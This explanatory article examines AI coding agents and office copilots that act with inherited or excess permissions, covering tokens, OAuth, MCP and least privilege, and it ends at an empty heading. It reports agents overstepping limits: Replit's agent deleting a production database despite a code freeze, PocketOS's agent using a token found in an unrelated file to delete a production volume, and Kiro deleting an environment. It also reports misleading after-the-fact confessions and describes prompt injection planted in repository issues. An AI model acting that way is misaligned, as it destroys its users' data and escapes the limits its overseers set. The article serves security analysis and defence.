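# AI coding assistants and copilots acting with excess permissions or in a user's name at work

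## How coding assistants and copilots get access to company systems

Coding assistants and office copilots are built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A coding assistant edits files, runs commands and uses online services for a programmer. An office copilot searches a worker's email, chats and documents to answer questions and draft text. To be useful, both need access to systems that companies normally restrict, and the access controls on those systems were set up for employees and ordinary software. An assistant therefore mostly uses access that somebody else already had. It may be able to do far more than its task requires, and an auditor who later checks the records may find only the employee's name.

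### The products

Early coding tools guessed the rest of a line while the programmer typed. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) survey 142 studies in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* and distinguish six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5, by what the tool does without permission and what a person still approves. At level 2, the tool proposes edits across a whole project and the programmer accepts or rejects them. At level 3, it runs commands itself, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine or a connected service. At level 4 and above, a person checks only the finished result. An assistant that chooses and carries out a series of actions is usually called an "agent". One product can work at several levels, depending on how it is used.

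Claude Code, made by Anthropic, runs on the developer's machine in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. Cursor is a code editor with an agent inside it. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), though most writing about it uses the older name. Other agents work in the cloud. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that gets a temporary computer for each task and, by default, can access only the code project named at the start. Cursor's *Cloud Agents* describes agents that can work across several projects at once, once an administrator has connected the company's code hosting to the account.

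Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub Copilot, is built into Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office apps. In the basic process Microsoft describes, the user types a request, and Copilot looks up relevant emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to a company's Microsoft data. Copilot adds what it finds to the request, sends both to a language model and returns the answer. Microsoft calls the lookup "grounding".

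### How a model acts

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. What lets it act is the software around it, which programmers call a harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a model operating within a harness, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives the procedure as a short loop, which in plain words runs as follows:

```
history = [the task]
repeat:
    reply = model(available tools, history)
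    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call: stop and show reply
    output = run the tools that reply asks for
    add output to history
```

A tool call is a request, written by the model in a fixed format, to run a command, edit a file or use an online service. The loop that runs these calls takes only 18 lines of code in the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) examines. If asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It can chain dozens of actions this way, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

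The harness, not the model, carries out each action in the loop, so the action happens with whatever access the harness has. The output of every tool goes into the same history as the user's own words, so a web page or a bug report reaches the model through the same channel as the task.

### Credentials, scopes and consent

When the harness contacts an online service, it must send a credential, a secret that the service accepts as proof that the request is allowed. Passwords are credentials, but the most important kind here is the token, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. Any program that has an ordinary token can use it. The service checks that the token is valid and looks up whose it is, but it cannot independently determine what kind of program sent it.

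Tokens often carry a scope, the set of operations and resources they cover. One token may let its holder read a single project, while another may let its holder change every project its owner can reach. A scope can only limit the access a token gets from its owner. As GitHub explains, a token has its owner's abilities, minus whatever its scopes or permissions exclude.

OAuth is the standard way to get such a token without handing over a password. The application sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, where the user sees what the application is asking for and agrees or refuses. If the user agrees, the service issues a token that the application uses from then on, including for requests the user had not thought of when consenting. Sometimes an administrator gives consent and the user is never asked. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets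 an administrator authorise a connection for the whole organisation, so that it already works when employees first log in.

The "MCP" in that title is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, first released in November 2024. A company or a volunteer writes an MCP server, a program that offers the functions of one service as tools, and any compatible assistant can then use them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. A call to list a project's open issues might look like this:

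```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_issues",
            "arguments": {"owner": "example-firm",
                          "repo": "webshop", "state": "open"}}}
```

When a coding assistant calls a tool, the model writes the call without a token, and the harness or the MCP server attaches the credential separately. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a protected server accepts a token issued by an OAuth authorisation server, and the assistant's software makes requests on behalf of the person or organisation that owns the data. The protocol defines how the token is sent, but whoever issues the token determines how much access it allows.

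### One request, four routes

Suppose a developer types "summarise the open issues in this repository". A repository holds a project's code and its history, in this case on GitHub, and an issue is a note filed there about a bug or a missing feature. The task requires only reading. The assistant can access the issues in four ways, and what GitHub receives depends on which one it uses.

The simplest way for an assistant to get access is to run as a process under the developer's account. Claude Code, once started in a terminal, can run any command that the developer could. For example, it can list issues on GitHub by running GitHub's command-line program, which still has the login that the developer set up months ago. Nobody has issued the assistant its own credentials. The operating system treats it as a program run by the developer, and GitHub receives the developer's token. Some requests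 also leave an entry in GitHub's audit log, the record of who accessed or changed what. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, such an entry contains a hash of the token (a fingerprint that identifies it without revealing it), the type of authentication and the scopes. All of these would be the same if the developer had typed the command.

Products restrict this route to differing degrees. Cursor runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can read the file system but write only to the project's folders and temporary directories. By default, the sandbox also blocks network access. Listing issues needs the network, so under the default settings the command would have to run outside the sandbox. In that case, according to Cursor's *Terminal integration*, a second language model checks the command for safety and for how well it matches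 the request, unless the user has already added it to a list of allowed commands.

The developer can instead give the assistant a delegated token through OAuth. If the assistant's maker has registered it as a GitHub App, the token works only where the user can reach the repository, the app has the required permission, and the app is installed on the account that owns the repository. GitHub attributes the app's actions to the user but also marks the app's involvement. A comment posted through the app shows the user's picture with the app's badge over it, and a log entry lists the user as the actor and records that the request used an app's token.

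A developer can also skip the OAuth consent page and give the assistant a personal access token, a credential that GitHub users create for their own scripts. The assistant can then act with the developer's authority, within the token's scopes. Unlike an OAuth token, a personal access token isn't tied to an app, so GitHub has no record that the assistant is using it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot comes closest to the delegated route. It retrieves only what the signed-in user has permission to open, and Microsoft states that running inside the company's Microsoft environment does not give it wider access. This limits what Copilot can reach, but the limit is only as tight as the user's own permissions, many of which may date from years when nobody searched through everything at once.

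A company may prefer an assistant that works under a shared identity. On GitHub, it can install an app that acts as itself, using a token that belongs to the installation rather than to an employee. GitHub recommends this for automated work without user input and attributes the activity to the app. The token expires after an hour. Whoever requests it can restrict it to named repositories and particular permissions, but GitHub notes that it gets all of the app's permissions by default. For the issue summary, GitHub attributes the reading of the repository to the app. The employee who asked for the summary can be identified only if the assistant passes that information on or keeps its own log.

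An assistant with a shared identity is also not limited to the user's own rights, as it would be with a delegated token. Goel (2026) points out in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that employees may then get material through the assistant that they could not open themselves. Some products still link the assistant's work to the person who requested it. Copilot cloud agent signs its commits (recorded code changes) as Copilot but, according to GitHub, names the developer who assigned the work as co-author and links to the session log.

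In the last route, an assistant gets access that nobody decided to give it. Developers' machines and build servers hold credentials in configuration files and in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to each program it starts. Goel describes how any shell command that an agent runs can use credentials stored in its environment, a situation that security researchers call ambient authority. For example, if the developer's login has expired and the request for issues fails, the assistant may search the project for another way in and successfully use a token from a file that the team uses to publish releases. GitHub then receives a valid request that appears to come from the token's owner, perhaps a colleague on holiday or an automated release account. The log can identify the token but cannot show that an assistant working for somebody else used it.

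### How much the assistant could have done

The developer gets the same summary in all four cases, but the cases differ in what else the assistant could have done along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this the agent's effective authority. It defines the term as the set of operations, each paired with a resource, that the agent can cause the surrounding system to perform at a given moment, either directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach.

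An assistant's effective authority includes every credential within its reach. For example, a developer may give an assistant a read-only token but run it on a laptop where the command line is logged in to GitHub with full rights and a project file contains a release token. The assistant can then act with the combined permissions of all three. Restricting one token changes little while the other credentials remain available, and the assistant's settings page will show only the token it was deliberately given.

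Excess privilege is the part of the effective authority that the task does not need, or E minus N, where E is the set of pairs that the assistant can bring about and N is the set that the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues work through almost exactly the request above. With a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope, an assistant connected through GitHub's MCP server has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository that the user can access. Summarising the issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. If the user has access to 50 repositories, there are about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task uses two of them. This count is rough, because not every tool acts on a repository and some tools are harmless, but a more careful count would still show a large excess.

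Least privilege is the principle that a program or person should have only the access a task needs. It is an old and uncontroversial rule in computer security, but assistants make it hard to follow because the access needed can change as the work proceeds. A developer may ask for a summary and then for a repair to a failing build, which requires writing to the code. During the repair, the assistant may discover that it needs a second repository. An administrator who grants access in advance has to guess what will be needed, and access broad enough for every task is more than each one requires.

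Excess permissions are riskier for an assistant than for the developer, who has the same 2,000 combinations available and does not misuse them. An assistant can misread a request, and it is open to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. The loop makes this possible because it puts the issues that the assistant fetches in the same history as the developer's request. For example, an outsider could file an issue whose last line tells AI assistants to add a certain software package to the project. An assistant with only the two reading tools could at worst produce a bad summary, but one with the full token could change the code.

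In a small test, Goel planted instructions in repository files and gave them to an undefended agent built on GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. The agent went beyond its task in nine runs out of ten. Vendors filter some of what reaches the model. GitHub, for example, removes hidden text from issues before Copilot cloud agent reads them and withholds comments by people without write access to the repository. A visible instruction would still reach the agent if it were in an issue that a trusted developer assigned without reading to the end.

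## Excess privilege in assistants that inherit their user's access

An administrator measuring an assistant's excess privilege can, at least in principle, work out its effective authority by listing the credentials and tools it can use. Working out what the task needs is harder, because that depends on what the user asked for and how the assistant goes about it.

*SkillScope* (2026) illustrates the problem with two requests to an agent that uses the same skill, a package of instructions and code that adds to what an agent can do. One user wants a repository analysis that takes the computer's setup into account, with the report sent to a configured address, which requires collecting information about the computer and sending it out. The other user wants only a local summary of risky recent changes, so the same collecting and sending would be over-privileged. *SkillScope* calls an action over-privileged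 if the task does not require it or if it goes beyond the authority the prompt conveys.

An action can be necessary for a task and still go beyond the authority the user gave. Suppose an assistant has to fix a failing test, and the only repair that works is to change a database that other teams share. A user who asked about one test did not obviously agree to that change. In the formula E minus N, N is therefore best read as what the assistant needs to do the task within the limits the user set.

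*Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that tests which permissions a coding agent needs when it follows a rule file, since an attacker can write a rule that makes the agent request more permissions than the work requires. The tool runs the agent on a task with every permission the rule requests, then runs it again without one of them, from the same project state and with the same tools and budget. If the agent still finishes, it probably did not need that permission. The test is less reliable when permissions overlap. If an agent can fetch a file through either of two tools, removing one at a time never stops it, so both look unnecessary although the agent needs one of them. The method also requires several runs of the task, so it is little help to a developer who plans to run the task only once.

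### Running as the user

A coding assistant on a developer's laptop has so much excess privilege because, by default, it runs under the developer's account, with access to all the developer's files and saved logins. Among the things agents inherit from their users, @IT, a Japanese trade publication, lists cloud credentials, the tokens that automated systems use to release software, and connections to production databases, the live ones that customers depend on.

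@IT also describes a case from December 2025 in which a user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. The assistant ran a deletion command that covered the user's entire home folder and erased data there, including the Mac's store of passwords, which the user could not recover. The task needed write access to only one project.

For most software, a developer decides in advance which permissions the program needs, and the list can be short because the program does a limited number of things. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that this does not carry over to agents because one language model can do the work of many different programs, with no developer to write a policy for each. There is only a user, who types a request and may know nothing about security. An agent therefore typically has the same access to all its tools for every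 task.

Not every agent works under a person's account. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 31% of organisations let agents operate under human identities, 43% relied on shared service accounts, and 52% gave agents identities meant for software. Some organisations do more than one of these. The survey covers agents of every kind, and organisations may not know about every assistant that developers run on their laptops.

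A local assistant can't always do everything its user can, because the products set some limits of their own. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in its Manual mode can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders, and it asks before reading anything outside them. Users can also put its commands in a sandbox that restricts files and network access. But a folder boundary doesn't restrict effects elsewhere. For example, a command sent to a cloud provider from the project folder uses the developer's login and takes effect in a data centre.

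### What developers let Claude Code do without asking

Claude Code keeps a list of the commands that it may run without asking, the ones it must ask about and the ones it may not run at all. In the settings file for a project, the list might look like this:

```
{"permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test:*)", "Bash(rm:*)"],
    "deny":  []}}
```

The first rule lets the assistant run the project's tests. The second lets it run "rm", which deletes files, on any file. Few people would write the second rule on purpose, but it can come about gradually. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule so it doesn't have to ask again, and the rule has to be broad enough to cover the next variation.

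The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public repositories on GitHub and counted the rules in them.

| Command allowed without asking | Share of files | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| find | 29.0% | Searching for files, and running any other command through one of its options |
| rm | 22.2% | Deleting files permanently |
| curl | 21.3% | Downloading from or uploading to any web address |
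| git push | 19.7% | Sending code to an online repository |
| python | 14.5% | Running any Python script |
| bash | 2.6% | Running any command at all |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Deny rules would not help much alongside some of the allowed commands. For example, an assistant that is forbidden to run "rm" but allowed to run Python can still delete files with a Python script. UpGuard also notes that permission to push code, even if the developer granted it for a hobby project, can apply to any repository the user can change, including an employer's.

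These figures cover only people who published, by accident or because they saw no harm in it, a file that developers normally keep out of shared repositories. They may be less careful than other developers, or more likely to be working on personal projects. Claude Code also reads settings from other places, including the company's, so the count misses any deny rules set there. The files list what a user allowed but not where the assistant ran, and permission to delete anything is harmless on a disposable computer that holds only a copy of the code.

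UpGuard also sells security products, and it claimed more in its publicity than its data support. UpGuard (2026) announced in a press release that one in five developers gave AI agents unrestricted permission to delete files. But the study counted settings files, and a developer can have one for each project. The safer conclusion is that broad rules are common among people who publish their settings. The sample doesn't show how common they are inside companies.

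### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the systems the service ran on.

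According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for their changes, although AWS normally requires it. A senior AWS employee described at least two such outages in recent months, the other involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

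In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, affecting a single service in one of its 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". An AWS role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that users configure which actions it can take.

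Some facts remain in dispute. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", while Amazon's published statement calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if something went wrong with Amazon Q Developer, but outside AWS's services.

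Amazon and the Financial Times's sources both describe excess privilege. Amazon says the engineer's role allowed more than anyone expected, and Kiro was working with the engineer's access. The sources say AWS had set its tools up this way, while Amazon says somebody had configured one role badly. If the sources are right, other teams had the same problem.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access and trained staff. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with the claim that the trouble was simply user error. That objection seems weak, since a second reviewer also catches human mistakes, and a company that had found a badly configured role would have good reason to require one. The rule's scope matters more, and The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies when an agent gets access.

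Amazon was also encouraging its staff to use these tools. It had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The French technology site Clubic suggests in *Problème IA ou humain ?* that this pressure may explain why engineers used Kiro in production with broad rights, but neither Amazon nor the sources confirm that.

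### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, an online coding platform. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the production system. According to @IT, he had repeated the instruction not to make changes 11 times.

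Lemkin had given his instructions in plain language, so they reached the agent as text in its history, along with everything else it had read, and did not remove its write access to the production database. In terms of the formula, the freeze reduced N, what the agent needed in production, to nothing, while E stayed the same. All the access to change live data was therefore excess privilege when the agent used it.

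When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated a confession that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. This is poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can generate a plausible confession as easily as any other text. The agent's output had also stated that Lemkin could not restore the database, but he restored it himself. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent on this point.

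Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production databases "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Both measures limit what the agent can do. Such limits are more reliable than better-worded instructions because they still hold if the agent misunderstands or ignores what the user wrote.

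### Does the assistant add any risk of its own?

There is a simple argument that inherited access is nothing to worry about:

1. The user has permission to do everything that the assistant can do with the user's access.
2. The assistant acts for the user.
3. So the assistant puts nothing at risk that was not at risk already.

The argument is partly right, because an assistant that only inherits access cannot open a file its user could not open, and a company that trusts a developer with the production database has already accepted the risk that the developer might destroy it.

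A user can have permission, in the sense that the system will accept the request, without anyone having decided that they should have that access. Joint research by the security vendors Cyera and Oso covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) and Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) both report that 96% of the permissions went unused. Oso explains that companies grant access to unblock a project or run a report and then never revoke it. Ev Kontsevoy, who heads the access-management company Teleport, wrote in a company report quoted by InfoQ (2026) that most organisations have "more groups and roles than employees".

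The 96% figure exaggerates how much of this access is unnecessary. The researchers watched for 90 days, which is too short to capture the access a finance team uses to close its annual accounts or the permissions an engineer holds for emergencies. Both vendors also benefit from a large number. Still, a smaller figure would support the same point. Companies tolerate old, unused permissions because employees mostly forget they have them or know to leave them alone, but an assistant may try any permission that could help it finish its task.

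The argument also assumes that the assistant uses only the access its user gave it, but in the deletion at the software company PocketOS, an agent used a token it had found.

An assistant acts for the user only as long as it does what the user meant. The user who wanted an old repository cleaned up did not want the home folder deleted. The deletion may still count as the user's action in law or in a company's records, but the user's permission to delete files was no reason to expect it.

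Even when it understands the task, an assistant may choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six was enough to do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrow one remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2.

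Failures made this worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Instructions to prefer narrow tools gave only limited protection once the failures began, which fits Lemkin's experience with his freeze. Yang and colleagues tested only models, so their results can't show whether developers would behave better. Many people also resort to administrator access after repeated errors. The results show that giving an agent a narrow tool is not enough to keep it from using a broad one that is also available.

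### Speed and the missing colleague

Even if the assistant understood every task as well as its user does, the conclusion that nothing new is at risk would not follow. Whether an action is possible is only part of the risk. A rough formula for the expected damage per day is

R = n × Σ p(x) h(x)

where the sum runs over every operation x in the effective authority E, n is the number of actions per day, p(x) is the chance that any one action is a mistaken use of x, and h(x) is the damage that x would do. The user and the assistant share the same E and the same h. They can differ in both n and p.

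The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if assistants and developers make mistakes at the same rate per command, an assistant could do more damage because it runs more commands. Suppose each makes one disastrous mistake per million commands. A developer who runs 100 commands a day would reach a million after 40 working years, while an assistant that runs 5,000 a day would get there in 200 working days. These numbers are invented, and many of the assistant's commands would only read files. But in this example, the assistant's error rate per command would have to be 50 times lower than the developer's to keep the daily risk the same.

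Speed also leaves people less time to step in. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, argues that an engineer's safety net had always been a colleague asking "are you sure?", and that Kiro had nobody to ask it that. Clubic similarly writes that a human developer with the same rights would have had to answer to a colleague for the choice. The Financial Times's account partly undermines this argument, because the engineers did not need anyone's approval either, so a person working alone could also have acted without a check.

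A person would probably still have had informal contact with other people. An engineer about to delete a live service tends to mention it to someone, or to wonder why nobody has done it before. Requiring an agent to submit its plan to a person can provide a similar check. Kiro's default of asking for authorisation is meant to do this, but it works only if the user leaves it on and reads the request. Developers review even ordinary code inconsistently. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but TechTarget reports that only 48% always checked it before committing it.

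### Could any other tool have done the same?

Amazon's strongest point is that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A badly configured role is dangerous whoever uses it. Excess privilege was also common before assistants. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code), which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. AWS had a more serious failure in October 2025, a 15-hour outage that took down Snapchat and Fortnite among others. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget.

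Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, took a position close to Amazon's. She told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. On this view, the remedy for Kiro is the same as for a careless engineer, and an investigation focused on the AI would overlook the role's permissions.

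The comparison is less convincing about how likely such an event is. A deployment script with too much access runs steps that someone wrote and a colleague can read beforehand. If none of those steps deletes the environment, the script's permission to delete it will probably go unused. An agent chooses its steps while it works, so it may use any permission it holds to complete the task. Given the same excess privilege, an agent is therefore more likely than a script to use it in a way that nobody planned.

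Measuring the increase in risk would require records of many incidents, and Amazon's are mostly private. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that the company's systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

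## Credentials the assistant finds for itself

Amazon's Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer running it. An assistant can also find a credential that nobody meant it to use, such as a token in an old configuration file, and send it to the service that issued it, which will usually accept the request. It is then hard to say whether anyone allowed the action, because "allowed" can mean several things.

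### Authenticated, authorised and intended

A request is authenticated if the service recognises the credential that comes with it. It is authorised if the credential's scope covers the requested operation and resource. It is intended if someone with the right to decide wanted that operation performed on that resource.

Authentication, authorisation and intent usually occur together, so people rarely need to separate them. When a developer types a command to delete a test database, the service recognises the developer's token, the token permits the deletion, and the developer wants the database gone. If the token only permits reading, the request is authenticated and intended but not authorised. If a thief sends the same command with a stolen token, the request is authenticated and authorised, but the developer did not intend it.

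A service checks authentication by looking up the token, and authorisation by comparing the request with the token's scope. Neither check can establish intention, because the request doesn't record what anyone wanted. Most services assume that whoever sends a valid credential intends the request. The Daily WTF, a website about software mishaps, defends this assumption because getting the right credentials is already quite difficult. That was reasonable while only people and their scripts sent such requests, but an agent may send one that nobody has considered.

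### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it used Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, to store its database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk. It also had a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes before they reach production.

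The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token it could use and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a site.

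The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. The essential part was this:

```
Authorization: Bearer [token]
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

"Bearer" means Railway accepts the token from whoever holds it, and a "mutation" is a request that changes something. The request identifies the volume by an ID and contains no mention of staging, production, or the domains Crane had made the token for.

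The volume held the production database. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how an agent working in staging came to use the volume's ID. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too. Crane restored the system from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect vehicles from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

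Two days later, on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The deletion request was authenticated because the token was valid, and authorised because the token covered everything in the account, including volumes. But Crane had wanted work done in staging, and nobody at PocketOS intended to delete the production database.

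A Railway spokesperson told TechRepublic, a technology news site, that a "rogue customer AI" was "granted" a token with full permissions (quoted in Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). This wording obscured the fact that Crane had created the token for another job and the agent found it. Railway also wrote on its own blog that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

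### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. His account differs from Crane's on several points.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Creating it brought no warning that it could delete data. Every Railway token has full powers. | It had account-wide scope. Narrower scopes existed, but the process did not make the choice obvious. |
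| Deletion | The API asked for no confirmation. | The API ran valid requests at once, as automated jobs expect. The dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, allowed 48 hours to undo. |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. | The deletion made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups off site. |
| Recovery | After more than 30 hours, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. | Railway recovered all the data. A support engineer had thought that somebody was already working on the ticket. |

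Each side is partly right about the token. Railway had account tokens, workspace tokens limited to one team, and project tokens that could be limited to one environment. It also supported OAuth for outside applications, and had announced in January that users could choose which workspaces or projects to share that way (Railway, 2026). Crane was therefore wrong to claim that tokens had no limits by environment or resource.

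Crane has a better case on operations. When The Daily WTF created a Railway project token, it was offered no choice of permissions, and the token could do anything within one environment. Apparently months after the deletion, a Railway user, 0xsikipon, complained on the company's forum in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that a project token can create and delete volumes but cannot rename them. Renaming is far less dangerous than deleting, but according to the post it requires a token with wider scope.

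Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" for Crane's token. That seems too generous to Railway, because Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and none of Railway's ordinary tokens was that narrow. If Crane had made a project token for the production environment, where a company would normally manage its public domains, the agent could still have used it to delete the production volume. A token limited to staging could not have deleted that volume, but it might also have been useless for managing the domains.

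Crane wants services to require approval through a channel the agent cannot use, such as text message or email, before they carry out a destructive request. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud providers have no such step, and argues that customers should protect themselves by using keys with narrow permissions and storing them safely. An approval step would also interrupt automated jobs that are meant to delete data, such as a nightly script that clears test databases.

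According to Railway (2026), volumes deleted through its API have remained recoverable for 48 hours since about 1 May. This delay does not check intention either, but it gives people time to notice that a request was unintended. It would have helped Crane, who contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It helps less if nobody looks at the system for a weekend. Some actions also have to take effect immediately, and a service cannot take back an email or a published password 48 hours later.

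Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. He concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue" this way. But the PocketOS agent bypassed the routes Railway had designed to be safe and sent its own request with a token stored on the machine. A company can install the MCP server and still have an old token on a laptop, although a deletion made with that token through the API would now be reversible.

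Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS, for handling the token carelessly and for relying on one provider for both its data and its backups. The Daily WTF says the token was in source control, the shared history of a project's code, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says this. Crane mentions only a file, and Abdelwahab mentions a token on the user's machine. The broader criticism is still fair. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, so he seems to have judged the risk of keeping it by the job he had made it for. But any person or agent who found it could use all of its permissions.

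Cursor's part is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes Cursor's promise, in its documentation, of guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The agent sent the request with curl, a command that UpGuard often found allowed in Claude Code settings. Crane does not say whether anyone had allowed curl in Cursor or approved this request. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

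Chandler also describes how Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site with a platform for managing courses, in March 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, had let the agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems, and said afterwards that he had relied on the agent too much. He could have prevented the deletion by running Terraform himself. Crane had not given his agent the job of managing Railway volumes, so to prevent the Railway deletion he would have had to think of the token in the unrelated file.

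### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. Its reply stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many headlines did the same.

As with the Replit agent, the model generated the reply after the event. The Daily WTF points out that a model can list the rules it broke simply because they are in its context window, the text it is working from. The question was also leading. Somebody who asks for an explanation just after losing a database will probably get an apology, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI agents can generate text to appease a user.

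The reply is unreliable even about the rules. The main safety rule it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is the program that records changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule as written did not cover the deletion. The reply applies the rule anyway, on the grounds that the deletion was far worse than the commands on the list. A sensible person would read the rule that way too.

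The reply suggests that the safety instructions were in the history, which fits Crane's statement that they match Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules. The reply cannot show that the agent believed it was working on a staging volume. Whatever the agent wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence of what it believed, but Crane published only the command and the later reply.

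The agent's search for a token does not require any motive worth confessing. Human developers who see the message "not logged in" often search their own files for one, and a model can do the same with a command like this:

```
grep -rl "API_TOKEN" ~/projects
```

The command lists all files containing "API_TOKEN" in a folder of projects. It changes nothing and is as ordinary as sending a web request. A filter that checks each command separately for danger may therefore miss when the assistant gains new access.

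### What Anthropic has seen in its own use

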